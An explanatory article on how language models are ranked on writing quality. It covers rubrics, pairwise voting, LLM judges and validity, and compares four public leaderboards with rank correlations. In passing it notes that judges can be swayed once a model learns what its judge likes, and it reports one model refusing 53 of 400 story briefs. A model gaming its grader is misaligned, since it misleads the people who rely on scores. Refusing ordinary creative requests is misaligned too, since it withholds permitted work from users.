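# How language models are ranked on writing, and why a single ranking of prose quality is hard to defend

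## How a model's writing is turned into a rank

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written instruction. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to draft letters, summarize documents and write stories. Various organizations rank the models on how well they write. They set writing tasks, grade the results, turn the grades into numbers and publish the models in order, best first, on a page usually called a leaderboard. These rankings often disagree, and following how one is made helps show how that can happen.

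The steps for ranking models on writing are much the same from one ranking to the next. Someone chooses the writing tasks, collects the models' responses, decides which qualities count, chooses a person or machine to grade them, has the responses scored, combines the scores and sorts the models. Two models and two short pieces of writing are enough to show every step.

### A contest between two models

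A *brief* is the instruction a model receives for a piece of writing, including any length, format or source material. Suppose a tester writes two briefs. One asks for a 200-word condolence note to a colleague whose father has just died. The other supplies a long report on flood defenses and asks for a 200-word summary for the town council. By choosing these briefs, the tester has decided that half of the test is about comfort and half is about facts. Ten summaries and one note would make a different test, even though it could have the same name.

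Next, models A and B write. A model's responses to the same brief usually differ somewhat, so the tester must decide how many to collect and at what settings. Creative Writing v3, a test the AI company xAI used in announcing a new model, collects three responses to each of 32 briefs, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025). The new model also appears twice on a public leaderboard, once in a mode that reasons before answering and once in a mode that answers immediately.

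The tester then chooses the *criteria*, the qualities on which a grader will score each piece, and writes them into a *rubric*, a list that describes what earns each score and sometimes gives the criteria different weights. A tester grading condolence letters could take criteria from *Impact of the condolence letter on the experience of bereaved families* (Kentish-Barnes, Chevret and Azoulay, 2016), which describes a planned trial in which intensive-care physicians would write to the relatives of patients who had died. Each letter had to recognize the death and name the deceased, mention the deceased, recognize the family member, offer help and express sympathy. Another tester might start from what bereaved people dislike. *Consoling the Bereaved* describes a study in which 105 bereaved young adults ranked advice, and attempts to minimize their feelings, as generally unhelpful. A note that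 contains all five parts and adds "at least he had a long life" would get full marks under a rubric based on the trial's list but lose some under one based on the young adults' rankings.

The *grader* is whoever or whatever scores the writing, such as a bereavement counselor, a few hundred members of the public, or another large language model (an *LLM judge*). Suppose the tester hires an editor to mark each piece out of ten on two criteria. The marks below are invented.

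| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Note: warmth | 9 | 6 |
| Note: keeping to the brief | 8 | 8 |
| Summary: accuracy | 5 | 9 |
| Summary: readability | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 7.75 | 7.25 |

Model A comes first. Its note was warm and its summary a pleasure to read, though the summary gave the wrong cost for the flood wall. If the tester had counted accuracy twice, because councilors will vote on these figures, B would have won 7.6 to 7.2 with the same writing. B would also have won if the tester had left readability out of the rubric, or had replaced the note with a second summary and the editor had marked it like the first. A reader who sees only "1. Model A, 2. Model B" can't tell that any one of these changes would have reversed the order.

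### Marks out of ten, or the better of two

The editor used *absolute scoring*, which gives each piece its own mark on a fixed scale. Inspect Evals' ready-to-run version of *WritingBench*, a public writing test with 1,000 briefs, uses the same method. Each brief has its own five criteria, and an LLM judge scores the piece on one criterion at a time, from 1 to 10, using a written description of each two-point band. For example, one brief asks for the outline of a research paper on saving energy in an office building's air conditioning. One of its criteria is methodological rigor, on which an outline with no meaningful discussion of method earns a 1 or 2, and a 9 or 10 requires validation methods, baseline comparisons and statistical analysis. The software averages the scores into an overall mean and a separate mean for each kind of writing. Anyone who runs the test can use a different model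 as the judge by changing one setting.

Many rubrics are much vaguer than this. For absolute scoring, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) instructs an LLM judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness and to return a single whole number from 0 to 100, without explanation. These criteria suit the flood summary, but they are odd for the condolence note because they omit warmth and it is hard to say what a complete condolence would be.

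The alternative is *pairwise comparison*. The grader sees both notes without the models' names and picks the better one or, under some rules, declares a tie. The best-known public example is Arena, a website where visitors type their own request, read two anonymous responses and vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names only after the vote, and votes by people who already know them do not count toward the official ranking.

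Votes of this kind give no marks to average, so Arena estimates a *rating* for each model. Ratings are numbers chosen so that the gap between two models' ratings matches how often one beats the other. Two models with equal ratings should each win about half their contests against each other, and the wider the gap, the more lopsided the results should be. Adding 200 points to every model's rating would change no predictions, because they depend only on the gaps. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes the site's four-digit scale as a cosmetic choice, made to resemble chess ratings. A rating also doesn't record why people voted as they did. If one visitor votes for A's note because it is kind and another because it is longer, each vote counts as one win.

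Testers seldom explain why they chose rubrics or comparison, according to Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *JudgmentBench*, although there are good reasons for each. A rubric leaves a record that others can check, but it can miss any quality its author did not foresee. Graders generally find it easier to tell which of two pieces is better than to score one, and comparing lets them consider qualities such as persuasiveness that are hard to list in advance, but their reasons are hard to audit afterwards. Yang and colleagues tried both methods on 30 legal tasks, using documents they had produced at three levels of quality. Practicing attorneys recovered the intended order far better by comparing than by filling in rubrics, and in less than half the time.

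For LLM judges, some evidence favors absolute scoring. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested responses containing features that a judge likes but that have nothing to do with quality. Pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with only 9% for absolute scores. This is compatible with the attorney experiment, because the attorneys' documents differed in quality, while these responses differed in features unrelated to it. Pairwise comparison may well be the better method when writing isn't tailored to the judge, but the riskier one when a model has learned what its judge likes.

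A leaderboard shows little of this. On the creative-writing list that Arena (2026) published on November 22, each model has a rank and a rating, some also have a price and a typical cost per task, and a few carry labels such as "Daily Driver." The list does not include the requests people typed, the reasons for their votes or any description of the voters. Arena does publish some of its voting data separately, and its leaderboards can show a "rank spread," the range of ranks that a model might plausibly hold given the statistical uncertainty. The spread is useful, but it covers only that uncertainty, so more votes will narrow it even if most of the requests were for one kind of writing.

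### Repeatable scores and valid ones

A grade is often called reliable if a second grader would give the same one. *Agreement* is the share of cases in which two graders reach the same verdict. Two people who each choose between A and B by tossing a coin will agree half the time, so researchers often correct the figure for chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports the corrected figure for its own reviews. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standardized tests for models. Each of 46 sampled benchmarks went to two reviewers, and their corrected agreement averaged 0.524. The reviewers were filling in a form about matters such as where a test's questions came from, which are presumably easier to settle than whether a note is moving.

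Graders can agree with each other and still be looking at the wrong thing. *Validity* is whether a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Writing quality is what social scientists call a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. A tester can only collect indicators of it and argue that they are good ones. Bean and colleagues divide that argument into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In the small contest, the phenomenon is skill at writing, the task is a note and a summary, the metric is the editor's marks, and the claim is that A writes better than B. The argument can fail at any part, and only 53.4% of the articles in the review offered evidence that theirs held.

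The trouble often starts with defining the phenomenon to be measured. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) distinguishes the broad "background concept" from the "systematized" one, which is defined explicitly enough to build a measuring instrument on. For the condolence note, the tester would have to decide whether "good" means well made, socially correct or actually consoling. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Steed and Bergman observe that many evaluations of AI systems do not state precisely what they measured.

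Two graders checking condolence letters for the physicians' five parts would agree almost every time, and would reach the same result a month later, but that wouldn't show whether the letters console anyone. Kentish-Barnes and colleagues tested this in a trial. Some relatives received a letter and others did not, and researchers telephoned both groups after one month and again after six, with questionnaires on anxiety, depression and grief. According to the evidence summary in *Implementation and Delivery of a Comprehensive Bereavement Program in Pediatric Palliative Oncology*, the letter alone did not reduce grief symptoms and may have made them worse. *It Was the Only Thing I Could Hold Onto, But…* (2017) reports interviews with relatives who had received the letters. They expressed gratitude and felt supported, but many were also ambivalent, and there were signs that a letter could bring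 the trauma back.

The trial shows that a note can satisfy a sensible rubric and every grader without achieving what the sender hoped for. It doesn't prove the five parts wrong, because it compared letters with no letters and so cannot show whether a good letter does more than a bad one. A different study found that a letter offering the family a consultation did reduce grief symptoms.

### Who relies on the order

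Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) point out in *The Trust Paradox* that companies often consult rankings when they choose a model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. The eight computer science researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed mostly distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough guides, and relied more on colleagues' recommendations. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who work with benchmarks in research, product development and policy. They found that a bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it adopted. This suggests that a wrong ranking harms buyers by leading them to reject a suitable model, as when a town council drops B from its shortlist because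 A ranks higher and so never tries the model that gets the flood figures right.

A grader's flaws matter more to developers, because they use graders to decide which texts a model should learn from and which of its responses to reinforce. A model that scores responses for this purpose is called a *reward model*, and it is usually trained on human preferences. xAI reports using strong general-purpose models as reward models to train Grok 4.1's style and personality. If a grader prefers poor prose, the next model will learn to write it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that LLM judges preferred model-written sections of academic papers to versions by human experts, both in direct comparison and with standard rubrics. The paper warns that training on such verdicts would produce more poor prose. It assumes that the experts wrote better, which will not be true of every published paper, but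 training amplifies whatever the grader favors in either case.

Laboratories also advertise with rankings. xAI's announcement featured both Creative Writing v3 and Arena's text leaderboard. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cited Kimi K3's place on Arena's text list when reporting the model's release by the Chinese company Moonshot. Arena sells evaluations to model laboratories and other businesses. A laboratory can lose customers if its model is ranked too low, and it has less reason to fix the model's prose if the rank is too high.

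### Opinion and weighting

Writing quality is not pure opinion, even though such an order changes easily. If it were, every rubric would be equally good and no grader could be mistaken. But A's summary got the cost of the flood wall wrong, which is a factual error. The bereaved young adults also broadly agreed that advice was unhelpful, though their subject is about as personal as any.

A more defensible claim is that writing quality has several parts whose importance varies by reader and task. The grieving colleague and the town councilor could accept every mark in the editor's table and still want different models. An engineer interviewed by Hardy and colleagues compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is worth tracking from week to week but is a poor way to compare two people's health. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined their target as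 a combination of abilities, and they recommend measuring each ability separately.

Some disagreement would remain even then, because relatives who received the same kind of letter reacted to it differently, and a more careful rubric would not have changed that. But much of the dispute over whether A or B writes better is about how to weight the criteria, and whoever makes a single list has to choose those weights before anyone reads it.

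## How far published writing rankings disagree

Two public rankings from around April 2026 put the same two models in opposite order. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation to AI developers, ranks Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first of 12 models for writing and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ninth on its *Leaderboards* page. A short-story benchmark by the developer Lech Mazur ranks GPT-5.4 first of 23 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fifteenth.

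### Four public rankings

Arena's creative-writing category has the loosest task of the four rankings compared here, because visitors write the briefs and judge the responses. On November 22, 2026, the category's page showed about 1.5 million votes on 425 models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two random models since March 2026, and it began counting those votes in May. These contests start partway through a conversation and tend to involve longer and harder requests. Arena found that voters in them favored the response on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same maker had written the earlier responses. It now corrects for both effects when it calculates ratings, and can also adjust for length and formatting.

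Mazur's benchmark is far narrower. Every brief asks for a short story that includes ten required elements: a character, an object, a concept, an attribute, an action, a method, a setting, a timeframe, a motivation and a tone. LLM judges read two stories written to the same brief and record which is better and by how much. Mazur corrects for the judges' measured bias towards one side of the pair, then turns the margins into a rating for each model. The judges had directly compared only 134 of the 253 possible pairs among the 23 entries on the April 2026 list, so some of the order depends on indirect evidence, such as placing A above C because A beat B and B beat C. Claude Opus 4.7, in third place, refused 53 of its 400 briefs, and Mazur rated it on the stories it wrote.

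Surge AI's ranking, Hemingway-bench, covers creative, business and everyday writing. Its ordinary requests include bedtime stories, complex business documents and emails to landlords, and its harder ones include writing in the style of 1950s Beat poetry. The graders are screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copyeditors and other experienced writers who work through Surge's own platform. They made more than 5,000 pairwise comparisons without knowing which model had written which response. They also scored each response overall and on eight qualities, including creativity, truthfulness, humor and "implicit intent," roughly what the person wanted but did not spell out. Surge has a commercial reason to show that skilled readers notice things that cheaper graders miss, though that doesn't make its results wrong.

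In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which xAI cited as Creative Writing v3, each model writes three responses to each of 32 briefs. A Japanese guide to the test, *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, explains that the judge could no longer tell the best models apart in the previous version. The new briefs therefore test things models do badly, such as humor, romance, tracking where people and objects are, and unusual first-person narrators. One LLM judge, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, first marks each piece against a rubric, and the marks give the model a provisional rating. The judge then compares the model's writing with that of similarly rated models on nine criteria, and gives the winner of each comparison one to five plus signs, depending on the size of the win. Software recalculates the rating until it settles.

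According to EQ-Bench's notes, as quoted in the guide, the judge model has its own preferences, and nothing corrects for any bias it may have toward its own writing. Surge, a competitor, reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time.

The leaders of the four lists are below. The EQ-Bench leaders come from *best llms for writing*, a page by EVY, which sells a writing assistant.

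| Place | Arena, November 2026 | Mazur, April 2026 | Hemingway-bench, around April 2026 | EQ-Bench, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.5 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5, level with Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

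Google has the first three places on Hemingway-bench, but its best model on Mazur's list is fifteenth. OpenAI has the first two places on Mazur's list and second place on EQ-Bench, but no model in Arena's top fifteen. Anthropic and Google each have seven of those fifteen places, and Meta has one.

Some of the disagreement arises because the lists date from different times. Arena's top five models all joined its list in September 2026 or later, so none of them could have appeared on the April lists. Hemingway-bench's ranking has also changed: Gemini 3 Flash was first and Claude Opus 4.5 third when Surge described its method, but the later table has Gemini 3.1 Pro first and Claude Opus 4.5 fifth. A fair comparison of two lists has to use models that appear on both.

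The ratings themselves also can't be compared across lists, because a point means different things on different lists. Only 43 points separate first from fifteenth place on Arena. On the chess rating scale that Arena imitates, a lead of that size predicts winning about 56% of contests. Mazur's top entry, by contrast, has an estimated 92% chance of beating a typical opponent from the list. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects benchmark results, notes on its page *Lech Mazur Writing* that Mazur's pairwise ratings depend on which models are in the pool. A model's rating can therefore change without any change in its stories.

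### A number for agreement

Spearman's rank correlation avoids the problem of scales by using only the order. Take the models that two lists share and number them again from 1 on each list, leaving out everything else. For each model, subtract one rank from the other and call the difference *d*. Square the differences, add them up and put the total into this formula, where *n* is the number of shared models:

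ρ = 1 − (6 × sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With six models, the squared differences in rank add up to 0 for identical orders and 70 for reversed ones. A total of 35 would give a correlation of zero, meaning that a model's place on one list doesn't help you guess its place on the other.

Because each move is squared, a model that moves five places adds 25 to the total, as much as 25 models that each move one place. One large move can therefore decide the result when the list is short.

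### Hemingway-bench against Mazur's list

Six models appear by name on both lists. GPT-5.4 has two entries on Mazur's, at different reasoning settings, and the table uses the higher one. The lower one is second overall and still ahead of the other five models, so using it would not change the order of the six.

| Model | Hemingway-bench, of 12 | Mazur, of 23 | Rank among the six, Hemingway-bench | Rank among the six, Mazur | *d*² |
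|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 15 | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 52, so the formula gives 1 − 312/210, or about −0.49, roughly halfway between unrelated and fully reversed. Almost all of the disagreement comes from three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro falls from first to last among the six, and the two GPT models rise. The two Claude models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 hardly move.

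Six models are too few to support much of a conclusion about the lists as a whole. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this negative would still occur by chance about 18% of the time. Removing Gemini 3.1 Pro changes the correlation to −0.10. Treating two differently named models as the same has a similar effect. Hemingway-bench includes Qwen3.5 Plus and Mazur's list includes Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which are Alibaba's hosted and downloadable versions of largely the same model. It does badly on both lists, and counting it as a seventh match changes the correlation to −0.07.

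The reversal of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 is much better established than the correlation. Both lists publish 95% intervals, which show how far a rating might plausibly move with a different sample of comparisons, and the two models' intervals do not overlap on either list. On Hemingway-bench, Gemini's interval runs from 1072 to 1114 and GPT-5.4's from 999 to 1044. On Mazur's list, GPT-5.4's runs from 3.79 to 4.35 and Gemini's from −0.92 to −0.47. More comparisons of the same kind would probably not change which of the two ranks higher on either list.

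The order of neighboring models is less certain. On Hemingway-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Gemini 3 Flash by five points, but their intervals overlap almost completely. GPT-5.4 placed ninth but could easily have placed sixth, because its interval overlaps with Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

Even the clear cases of disagreement may partly reflect different reasoning settings. Mazur's table specifies the setting for most models, while Hemingway-bench gives only model names, so the two may have tested GPT-5.4 at different settings. This could matter because a model that plans at length before writing might handle ten required elements better than the same model answering at once.

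### Mazur's list against Arena's

Arena's list is much longer, but it is hard to match with Mazur's. Its page gives ranks only for the top fifteen models and for those without enough cost data to appear on a chart of price against performance. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most interesting pair, are in neither group, so they can't be included. Eleven models can still be compared across the two lists.

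| Model | Mazur, April 2026, of 23 | Arena, November 2026, of 425 | Rank among the eleven, Mazur | Rank among the eleven, Arena | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 145 | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 7 | 155 | 4 | 10 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8 | 128 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| GLM-5 | 9 | 54 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 | 94 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
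| ERNIE 5.0 | 17 | 91 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18 | 96 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19 | 117 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21 | 276 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 130, which gives a Spearman correlation of about 0.41. That is moderate agreement, but with only eleven models the correlation would have to reach about 0.62 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

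Most of that agreement comes from the ends of the table. Both lists have the two Claude models at the top and gpt-oss-120b, an older open model from OpenAI, at the bottom. When the other eight models are re-ranked without those three, the correlation is about −0.52. GPT-5.2 and Mistral Medium 3.1 are the top two of the eight on Mazur's list and the bottom two of the eight on Arena. The exact figure deserves little weight, because choosing which rows to drop after seeing the table can make a correlation look worse. But it is common for a few very strong or very weak models to make two lists agree overall, even when the lists disagree about everything in between.

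Buyers usually choose among models of roughly similar strength, so the overall correlation between rankings can reassure them even when the rankings disagree about which of those models is best.

The seven months between the lists probably matter less than they seem to, because new models push old ones down Arena's list but don't by themselves change the order of the old ones. A bigger problem is that the two lists may have tested different versions of the same model. Arena's entry for GPT-5.2 uses high reasoning, and Mazur's uses medium. Arena's entry for Kimi K2.5 is the "Instant" mode, and Mazur's doesn't specify one. Arena also has two entries for DeepSeek V3.2, and using the one with a thinking mode instead would raise the correlation to 0.45.

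The two rankings also disagree widely about xAI's Grok 4.20, which the calculation leaves out. A beta version is last of the 23 on Mazur's list, with an estimated 2% chance of beating a typical opponent. Arena gives a beta version a rating of 1,464, only 18 points below fifteenth place. The two betas have different labels and may not be the same model, but it is hard to believe that their writing differs enough to explain the gap.

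### Where the lists agree

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks near the top of all three lists with matched models. It is fourth on Hemingway-bench, fourth on Mazur's list and seventh on Arena, where it is ahead of several newer models. It was a reasonable pick in spring 2026 for a reader who wanted a safe choice.

Weak models also tend to rank low whoever is grading, since large differences in quality are easy to see. Surge's judges found Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model from Meta, verbose and generic, and it ranks 237th on Arena. Most of the models at the bottom of Arena are from 2023. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training small models to write better fiction, compared models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The one with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) won only 12.1% of its contests against the one with 8 billion, and 1.8% against the one with 14 billion.

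Two writing rankings could agree about which models are weak simply because weak models are worse at most things. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) compared three writing rankings with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam that doesn't test writing. The correlation was 0.87 for Arena's creative-writing scores, 0.77 for EQ-Bench and 0.47 for Mazur's benchmark, which at that time averaged marks from LLM judges. These correlations use scores rather than ranks, and the sets of models differ, so the three figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a model's exam score is a strong predictor of its place on Arena's writing list.

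Some evidence suggests that the three rankings have something in common besides general ability. Schapiro and colleagues gave the models a test that asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible. Software scores the answer by how far apart the words are in meaning, so "hammer" and "justice" score higher than "hammer" and "nail." The scores correlated with all three writing rankings, at 0.49 for Arena, 0.76 for EQ-Bench and 0.61 for Mazur. The link remained after the researchers removed the part of each writing score that the general-ability exam could predict.

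Calling that something writing skill would be a stretch, because a simple word-picking algorithm that can't write at all averaged 94.1 on the noun test, against 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. Only 21 models had scores on both the noun test and Mazur's benchmark. Still, the result more or less rules out that the rankings are noise or merely measure the same thing as the exam.

### Too many differences at once

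Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first on Hemingway-bench and fifteenth on Mazur's list, and none of these comparisons can show why. Mazur and Surge used different briefs, kinds of grader and grading instructions, and perhaps different reasoning settings. Several explanations fit the two ranks equally well. Gemini may be poor at fitting ten assigned elements into a short story. Or its stories may be fine, and Mazur's LLM judges may mark down something in its prose that professional writers enjoy. Its first place on Hemingway-bench may also come from emails and business documents, which Mazur doesn't test.

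GPT-5.2 ranks fifth of 23 on Mazur's stories but eleventh of 12 on Hemingway-bench, Surge's mixture of writing tasks. The difference in tasks does not easily explain this gap. Surge's judges found the model excellent at emails and marketing copy and weaker at creative work, so it should do worse on a test made up entirely of short stories. Perhaps writing a story with ten required ingredients takes the same care with instructions as writing a business email, in which case "creative writing" is too broad a name for what either list measures. Or perhaps the gap comes from differences between the graders.

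Differences between human and automated graders may explain some of the disagreement, because the two lists that rely on human votes agree better with each other. Hemingway-bench and Arena both publish ranks for seven of the same models. In Hemingway-bench's order, with Arena ranks in parentheses, they are Gemini 3 Flash (35th), Gemini 3 Pro (14th), Claude Opus 4.6 (7th), Claude Opus 4.5 (33rd), Kimi K2.5 (128th), GPT-5.2 (145th) and Qwen3 Max (126th). The Spearman rank correlation for these models is about 0.64. But the two lists also use similar tasks, since both are based on the kinds of requests people really make and neither requires ten elements. Even if all the rankings used the same tasks, seven models would be too few to show whether the graders explain the disagreement.

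Changing only the grader shows how much it affects a ranking. *Rubric Curriculum RL* did this on a small scale with EQ-Bench's test. Three judges, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, each graded three versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model: the original, one trained with an existing method and one trained with the paper's own. In pairwise comparison, all three judges rated the paper's version highest and the original lowest, but by different margins. The paper's version beat the original in 69.3% of contests with GPT-5.2 as judge, 65.4% with DeepSeek and 59.2% with Claude.

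Changing the scoring method made more difference than changing the judge. When Claude gave rubric marks out of 100 instead of comparing pairs, the paper's version fell from first to last, with 40.0 against 40.8 for the original and 41.1 for the other trained version. The marks are so close that this could be chance, and the other two judges ranked the versions in the same order with both methods.

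The experiment used three versions of one small model, two of which had been trained to write better fiction. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from different companies and both write well, so judges may well disagree more sharply about them. Surge's professional writers and Mazur's LLM judges would have to grade the same stories before anyone could tell how much of the two models' reversal in rank is due to the graders.

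## The separate qualities of a written answer and how each is measured

Even if Surge's writers and Mazur's LLM judges read the same stories, one group might be grading the prose and the other the plot. A tester can separately measure at least five qualities of good writing. Style is the choice of words, rhythm and tone. Coherence is how well the parts of a text fit together. Factual accuracy is whether its claims are true, and instruction following is whether it meets the requirements of the brief. Judgment, the hardest to measure, is knowing what to include, what to leave out and what the reader needs but did not ask for.

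An answer can do well on one quality and badly on another, as the town council's flood summary from the invented contest between models A and B can show. In this version, the brief allows only 40 words and asks for a neutral tone. According to the report on flood defenses, the river has flooded the town three times in ten years. The proposed wall would be 1.2 kilometers long, cost $4.2 million, take two years to build and protect 340 homes. Another 60 homes, on Mill Lane, would lie outside it.

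Summary A:

> The river has flooded homes three times in ten years. A 1.2-kilometer wall would protect 340 homes. It would take two years to build and cost $2.4 million, which is a small price for keeping them dry.

Summary B:

> The proposed flood wall is 1.2 kilometers long. It would protect 340 homes. It would cost $4.2 million. It would take two years to build. It would not protect the 60 homes on Mill Lane.

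Most people would call A better written. It has rhythm and an image, while B starts four sentences in a row with "It would." But A swaps two digits of the cost, understating the cost of the wall by $1.8 million. It also mentions floorboards that aren't in the report and leaves out Mill Lane, whose residents may well be at the meeting.

### Style

The measures of style that are easiest to compute are counts. One of them divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. A scores 0.88 and B scores 0.74, because B repeats itself. Most readers also prefer A, but the agreement is partly luck, since A's 40 words would still score 0.88 if they were put in alphabetical order. The ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so it is only useful for comparing texts of similar length.

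Counts are more useful in imitation tests, where the brief asks for the style of a particular writer. Software can compare sentence lengths, or how often the writer and the model use very common words such as "the," "but" and "of." A close match shows surface similarity, but a reader still has to judge whether the imitation works. Surge AI describes a test that asked for a short story about going from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. According to the writer who judged it, one response caught Brown's Southern voice fairly well but crammed four metaphors into its first five sentences, and never used the voice for the social commentary that is the point of Brown's novels. EQ-Bench's LLM judge picked that response, while Surge's writers unanimously preferred the other one. Surge chose the example to criticize a competitor, so it doesn't show how common the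 problem is.

Expert ratings are slower than automatic counts, but they can cover qualities that no count captures. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the more detailed schemes, the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, for short stories. It adapts an established psychological test that asks people for, say, unusual uses of an object, and scores their ideas on number, variety, originality and detail. Eight experts in creative writing turned those four dimensions into 14 yes-or-no questions about a finished story, covering much more than style. One question, on pacing, is whether the story compresses and draws out time in a way that feels appropriate and balanced.

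Ten other experts then applied the test to 48 stories, with three experts judging each story and giving written reasons for every answer. The 12 stories by professional authors passed 84.7% of the tests on average. Stories by ChatGPT passed 9%, and those by Claude 1.3, the best of the three models, passed 30%. The models date from 2023, so the gap is out of date, but the level of agreement among the experts is still relevant. They agreed only moderately on individual questions, at 0.41 after correction for chance. Their total scores for a story agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.69. The test is therefore more reliable for ranking whole stories than for measuring a single quality such as pacing.

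In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) replaced the yes-or-no answers with marks from 1 to 10 and used three LLMs as reviewers. They dropped one because it gave a 10 in 93% of cases, which made it useless for telling stories apart. The other two used more of the scale but agreed poorly, scoring 0.206 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. A detailed question about pacing evidently doesn't guarantee a meaningful mark.

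### Coherence

Long texts have much more room for contradictions than 40-word ones. Surge's team has seen stories in which a character sits in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that wasn't there.

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConStory-Bench, a test that automatically counts contradictions within a story. Its 2,000 briefs ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An LLM scans each story for passages that might conflict, looking separately at the timeline and plot, the characters, the rules of the story's world, factual details and the narration. It then compares passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. In one story it flagged, a lady in Victorian London takes out an iPhone. For every contradiction, the LLM quotes both passages, records their locations and explains the problem, so that a person can check the verdict.

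Counting errors per story would favor models that write very little. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-5's stories averaged 9,050 words and GPT-4o's only 1,241. Li and colleagues therefore divide the errors by the length, which gives 0.11 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5 and 0.71 for GPT-4o. They also rank the stories written to each brief by a second formula, in which *w* is the number of words and *e* the number of errors:

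quality = *w* / (1 + *e*)

The second measure favors long stories and has no upper limit. LongWriter-Zero, a model trained to write at length, ranks ninth of 21 systems on errors per 10,000 words but third on the second measure. Its stories averaged 13,393 words, so it gained places partly by exceeding the length in the brief. *ConWriter* (2026) reused 20 of the briefs on newer models and required each story to reach a minimum length. This stops models from looking consistent by writing less, but they can still write too much.

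The checker misses many errors. To test it, Li and colleagues had an LLM plant 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The checker found 55% of them, and two professional web novelists found 17%. The novelists were paid a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so they were probably skimming, though software may well be better than people at this kind of proofreading. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make on their own.

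Even a checker that found every contradiction would measure only part of coherence. It would count an unreliable narrator's lies as errors, because the method can't distinguish deliberate contradictions from accidental ones. And a story can be free of contradictions because it contains few details or because its scenes are unrelated.

### Factual accuracy

To measure accuracy in anything longer than a one-line answer, testers usually split the text into single claims and look for evidence on each one. If a text makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then:

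share supported = *S* / *T*

Summary A makes six claims, which are that the river has flooded three times in ten years, that the water came up through the floorboards, and that the wall would be 1.2 kilometers long, keep the river out of 340 homes, take two years and cost $2.4 million. "A small price for dry feet" is an opinion, so it doesn't count. The report supports four of the six claims, so A scores 0.67. It supports all five of B's claims, so B scores 1. The formula treats A's two unsupported claims alike, although the wrong cost could change a vote and the detail about the floorboards probably won't.

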